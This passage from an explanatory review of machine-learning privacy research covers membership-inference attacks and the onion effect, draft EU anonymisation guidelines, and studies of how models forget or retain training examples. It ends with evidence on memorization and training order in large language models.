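and added random noise to the updates. An image with a score of 1 or less keeps its full weight, while one with a score of 2 keeps about 14%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate fell from about 18% to 0.6%, with no significant loss of accuracy.

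The noise was essential, since weighting alone reduced the true-positive rate only to about 9%, while noise alone reduced it to about 4%. The highest original scores were close to 7, which gives those images a weight of roughly 0.000006, so weighting them is almost the same as deleting them. The modest effect of weighting alone is therefore what one would expect from the onion effect. Noise also protects the images that keep their full weight.

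The result is promising, but the evidence comes from one attack on one dataset, with models that were only about 70% accurate. The method omits the cap on each example's contribution that differentially private training uses, so it has no formal guarantee. The researchers also did not compare it in detail with well-tuned differentially private training. Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr had found in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses Are Misleading* (2024) that such training outperformed the empirical defences they tested, even when its formal guarantee was weak.

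Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) later added in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that the weighting and noise did not visibly shift risk to other records, but that the original project did not examine this in detail. A direct test would follow the same images before and after the change, as Carlini and colleagues did, and check whether any became easier to attack.

### Testing under the European draft guidelines

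The onion effect also matters for deciding whether a model is anonymous, since European data protection law does not apply to anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body that issues guidance on this law, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* on 7 July 2026. The public consultation ran until 30 October, according to White in *EDPB discusses draft anonymization, AI web scraping guidelines*.

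Brännvall and colleagues examine what the draft would require of privacy tests. One of the draft's tests compares what someone can infer from data produced with and without a person's records, much as LiRA compares IN and OUT models. The risk of re-identification must be insignificant for every individual, and an attack can count as successful even if it works on only one person. Carlini and colleagues expected the attacker to identify 23 members and found 135, but by this standard even 23 could be a problem.

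The draft also notes that data can stop being anonymous as attacks improve or more information becomes available, and the EDPB calls periodic reassessment good practice. The onion effect is another reason to test again whenever the training data changes. Brännvall and colleagues argue that a retrained model is a new release and needs its own assessment. But a company that has published the old model's weights can't withdraw the copies, and anyone who kept one can compare it with the new model.

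Brännvall and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of a company that tests its model, finds no significant leakage and releases it. Someone then asks the company to erase their data. The earlier test averaged over many records, so it provides little information about that person's record. If the company has deleted the original training data, it can't repeat the comparison. The researchers therefore want testers to try their method on cases where the answer is known, then state the smallest leak it can detect. If a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand, a few real leaks among 1,000 training records would be hard to tell from false alarms.

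The draft gives no guidance on whether retraining or approximate unlearning would satisfy a request under laws that require erasing the original data. Brännvall and colleagues also leave open whether companies should rely on unlearning after release or on noise and other protections during training.

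## Testing whether examples seen early are forgotten

Retraining without an example deliberately removes its influence. Ordinary training may also remove some of it, because every update on new data changes the model's weights and can overwrite traces of older data. A large language model often sees each document only once, so a document from the start of training may go unused for the rest of it. The traces might still last if early examples steer the model in a direction it never leaves. Jagielski and colleagues tested which effect is stronger.

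### Forgetting as a failed attack

By their definition, a training algorithm forgets an example if a privacy attack has a success rate of at most α k steps after the example was last used. A step is one update of the model's weights. If the attack is membership inference and α is 50%, the algorithm has forgotten the example once the attacker can do no better than guess. An example that the model never memorized counts as forgotten at k = 0, so the researchers focused on examples that the attack could detect at first. Differential privacy is stricter because it limits attacks from the moment the model trains on the example.

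Earlier research measured forgetting by accuracy. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) counted how often a network got a training image wrong after getting it right. About 31% of the CIFAR-10 training images were never forgotten in this way in any of five runs, and those that were tended to look unusual. But a model that misclassifies an image may still have a lower loss on it than if it had not been trained on it, and an attacker can use that difference. In one test by Jagielski and colleagues, accuracy on the target images had levelled off after 20,000 steps, as if the model had forgotten them, but the attack's precision (the share of its "member" guesses that were right) was still about 70%.

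### Planting examples and then dropping them

To measure forgetting, the researchers trained two models on the same ordinary data and gave one of them some extra examples. Both models then continued on the ordinary data alone, while the researchers repeatedly tested whether an attack could tell which model had received the extras. They planted the extra examples in two ways:

- **INJECT** trains on ordinary data up to a chosen step, updates the model on the planted examples there, and then returns to ordinary data. It suits large datasets that a model passes through once or a few times, where an example's position matters.
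- **POISON** mixes the planted examples into the data from the start and removes them after a set number of steps. It suits smaller datasets with many passes. It also resembles pretraining on sensitive data and then fine-tuning on something else.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the two procedures gave similar results when each planted image was used ten times.

### How quickly the attacks weakened

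| Data and model | Procedure | Soon after last use | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, image classifier | INJECT, 10 repetitions | 100% attack precision | About 65% after 10 epochs |
| LibriSpeech, speech recognizer | POISON, 20 copies | Exposure of 14.0 bits | 5.6 bits after 10,000 steps, about 2 after 50,000 |
| C4, language model with 110 million parameters | INJECT, 1 to 100 copies | Exposure of up to about 2 bits | About 1 bit, the baseline, within 10,000 steps |

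The LibriSpeech canaries were random words read aloud by a synthetic voice. Their exposure fell by 8.4 bits in the first 10,000 steps, which made them about 330 times harder to guess. The language model's result is weaker evidence, because its canaries' exposure was never more than about one bit above the level expected for unseen text.

On ImageNet, the attack still worked a little after ten epochs, or about 50,000 steps. The researchers measured its precision at a false-positive rate of 10%. With equal numbers of members and non-members, a precision of 65% means the attack still identified about 19% of the planted images, compared with 10% for guessing. The attacker in this test was unusually well informed, with access to the model from just before the injection. But a false-positive rate of 10% is a thousand times the rate in the onion experiments, so the measure could miss a few images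 that the attacker could still identify with near certainty.

### What slows forgetting

Repetition had the clearest effect. Attack precision on ImageNet took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70% for images repeated ten times, but was already below that level within 200 steps for images used once. Hard images, the outliers on which a fully trained model has a high loss, were easier to attack at first and also took longer to forget than easy ones.

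Repetition also explains an apparent conflict with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who followed memorization scores over 60 epochs. No document's score fell significantly, and about 59% of the RealNews documents had scores that rose throughout. But their models trained on every document in each epoch, so k never exceeded the length of one epoch. INJECT and POISON test what happens after examples are dropped from training, which Zhang and colleagues' experiment did not.

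The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, affected forgetting mainly when it changed during training. The ImageNet training cut it by a factor of ten at epoch 60. Attack precision on images injected in epoch 59 was still high 14,000 steps later, because the later updates were a tenth as large and overwrote less. The model forgot images injected just after the cut unusually fast, perhaps because it was temporarily unstable. Changing the learning rate for the whole run had little effect, as did changing the momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. Model size also had little effect, although the largest network forgot hard images more slowly.

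A falling learning rate can also protect the last examples a model sees. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that divided the training data into ten parts and always used them in the same order. With a constant learning rate, the last parts were the most vulnerable. When the rate gradually declined, vulnerability dropped sharply near the end, because the final updates were too small for the model to memorize much.

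### Random data as an explanation

Jagielski and colleagues propose that examples become hard to detect partly because the attacker doesn't know which data came after them. They prove this for a simple task, estimating the mean of Gaussian data. The model θ is the current estimate, and each step moves it towards a new example x:

θ_new = θ − 2η(θ − x),

where η is the learning rate. Suppose two runs start from the same θ, but the first trains on an example v and the second on −v. Both then take k steps on random examples with covariance Σ, which describes how widely the data spreads in each direction. The average gap between the two models shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η at every step. Meanwhile, the random examples scatter the result of each run and make the remaining gap harder to see.

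Theorem 1 limits how different the two sets of possible outcomes can be after k steps. For any learning rate between 0 and 1/2,

Rényi divergence of order α ≤ (2α/k) v′Σ⁻¹v.

Here α is the order of the divergence, no longer the attack's success rate. The Rényi divergence is zero when two distributions are identical, and a small value limits how well any attack can tell them apart. The term v′Σ⁻¹v measures how large v is relative to the spread of the data. In one dimension it is v² divided by the variance, so extreme examples take longer to forget.

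For k = 10 and η = 0.1, the bound is 0.2α times v′Σ⁻¹v. The proof also gives the exact value:

8α × η(1 − η)(1 − 2η)²ᵏ / (1 − (1 − 2η)²ᵏ) × v′Σ⁻¹v ≈ 0.0084α × v′Σ⁻¹v.

The bound is about 24 times too high here because it must hold for every allowed learning rate, including rates so small that the model hardly moves. At a fixed learning rate, the divergence soon falls almost exponentially. If v is three standard deviations in size, the best possible attack distinguishes v from −v about 99% of the time after one step, 58% after ten and 51% after twenty.

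Real training data isn't Gaussian and neural networks are far more complicated than the theorem's setting, so the researchers use the theorem only for intuition. It matches two of their experimental results, that attacks weaken with time and that unusual examples take longer to forget.

### When the traces remain

An attacker who knows all the other training data and its exact order can undo this protection by repeating the training with and without the target example and checking which result matches the real model. In the mean-estimation task, the two retrained models differ by (1 − 2η)ᵏ times their original gap, which is tiny for large k but never zero.

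Jagielski and colleagues tried this attack on classifiers trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. The paper's text reports that the attack was 97% accurate after 95 further epochs with logistic regression, a simple classifier, and attributes the 3% error to small random differences in GPU calculations. A figure caption instead describes a neural network and perfect accuracy after 45 epochs. In both versions, the attack hardly weakened, while an attacker without this knowledge steadily lost accuracy.

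This comparison also shows why a failed attack does not prove forgetting, which the researchers acknowledge. They expect the same trends to hold against stronger attacks, but suggest that early examples might turn out to last longer if an attack made better use of the path of training. Forgetting may also not be permanent, since some e-mail addresses in the onion-effect experiments became extractable only after later training on related text.

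Even without knowing the data order, an attacker can succeed if one example pushes training towards a different final solution. The researchers constructed such a case with k-means, a method that divides data into a fixed number of clusters and represents each by its center. They asked for two clusters from data that eventually has three groups, at about −1, 0.03 and 1:

1. The first dataset has ten points near −1 and ten near 1. In half of the cases it also contains the target, an outlier at −0.01.
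2. Without the outlier, the centers are near −1 and 1, and the boundary between them is near 0. With it, the left center moves to about −0.91 and the boundary to about 0.045.
3. A second dataset adds 100 points from each of the three groups. The middle group, around 0.03, mostly joins the right cluster if the outlier was absent and the left cluster if it was present.
4. The cluster that gains these points moves towards the middle and attracts the rest. The final centers are near −1 and 0.5 without the outlier, or near −0.5 and 1 with it.

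An attacker who sees only the final centers can therefore tell whether the outlier was in the training data. The attack was right in 97% of 200 trials and never wrongly reported the outlier as present. Training on more data doesn't make the model forget the outlier, because the new points reinforce the choice that the outlier caused.

Such cases are possible because k-means has a non-convex objective, so training can settle on different solutions. Non-convexity also limits formal privacy guarantees. Differentially private training adds noise to every update, and its standard guarantee assumes that the attacker sees all the intermediate models. For convex problems, researchers had proved stronger guarantees when only the final model is released. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) called the non-convex case an open question. *It's Our Loss* (2024) then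 constructed a non-convex problem in which the final model leaks as much as the whole sequence of models. Developers of neural networks therefore can't assume a stronger guarantee just because they keep the intermediate models secret.

### Evidence from larger language models

Early experiments on language models suggested that training order had no effect on memorization. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that later studies with better methods found that models memorize examples more when they appear later in training. Hayes and colleagues saw the same tendency with LiRA, although the length of an example also affected its risk.

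In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained six one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, inserting biographies, book passages and test questions only during a chosen quarter or half of training. The model that received these texts only in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training. Inserting them only in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading them throughout training. The researchers therefore recommend placing sensitive data early in training. But their tests rely on the loss and on whether the model can complete or choose the right text. They describe the results as lower bounds on memorization, so a stronger membership inference attack might still detect some of the early text.

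A more sensitive comparison did find traces of early examples. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the 50-billion-token final stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. They replaced some of the data with new documents and compared the result with the original model, whose training data was otherwise the same and in the same order. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect. Early and late documents still ended up with similar effects. Because the learning rate fell throughout the stage, early documents produced larger updates, but their effects had more time to fade.

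The researchers then put both models through the official post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. About 89% of the documents' average effect remained. Developers therefore can't count on a later stage of training to erase data from an earlier one.

These traces are rarely enough to identify a single document. Even with the original model for comparison, a standard attack that used one threshold for all types of text caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false-positive rate. A refined score raised this to 8.8%, and separate thresholds for each type of text raised it to 31.4%. Combining evidence from several documents makes detection much easier. With 13 inserted documents, each paired with a similar one left out of training, a statistical test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection.

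With enough text, the order in which a model saw its training data can be detected. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used this to check whether one model derives from another. They measured the probability a model assigned to each training sequence and correlated it with the sequence's position in training. The correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1, far too small to reveal much about one example. But a correlation of 0.01 is about a tenth of a standard error from zero with 100 sequences, and about ten standard errors with a million. They could still detect the order of the data in a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model's first epoch after the model had trained on another 544 billion tokens.

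This doesn't contradict Jagielski and colleagues, whose definition concerns attacks on individual examples. One person's record may be safe from such attacks even though a publisher can show that a model was trained on its archive.

A model can also retain some information about when it saw a training example. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on six similar datasets in turn, each about different people under invented names. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations could distinguish names in the first dataset from names in the last with over 90% accuracy. After the model was trained for 30 more epochs on all six datasets mixed together, the classifier was still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This information about timing would not be enough for an attacker to recover the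 training text.

Some rare sequences also remain extractable word for word. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, looked for the reason in Pythia, a family of open language models. They compared memorized sequences that occurred at most five times in the training data with those that occurred more often. For each sequence, they estimated whether updates on other data raised or lowered the model's loss on that sequence.

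For the frequent sequences, updates on other data increasingly worked against what the model had memorized, so the model needed repeated exposure to retain them. For the rare sequences, other updates were on average almost perpendicular to the direction that would have affected the model's memory of them, so they remained memorized. Other updates also had little effect on rare sequences that the model had not memorized, but training on the memorized ones had lowered their own loss more effectively.

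This need not conflict with the finding that repetition slows forgetting, because the two studies chose their examples differently. Jagielski and colleagues varied how often they repeated comparable planted examples. Eichin and colleagues chose natural sequences that the final model could still reproduce, so their memorized group excluded rare sequences that the model had learned and then forgotten. They also used only 32 sequences per group and simulated the updates from saved checkpoints, leaving out the part of each update that carries over from earlier steps. Their results can suggest why certain rare sequences last, but can't show how many do. A developer who places a sensitive record early in training would still need to test the final model for that record.
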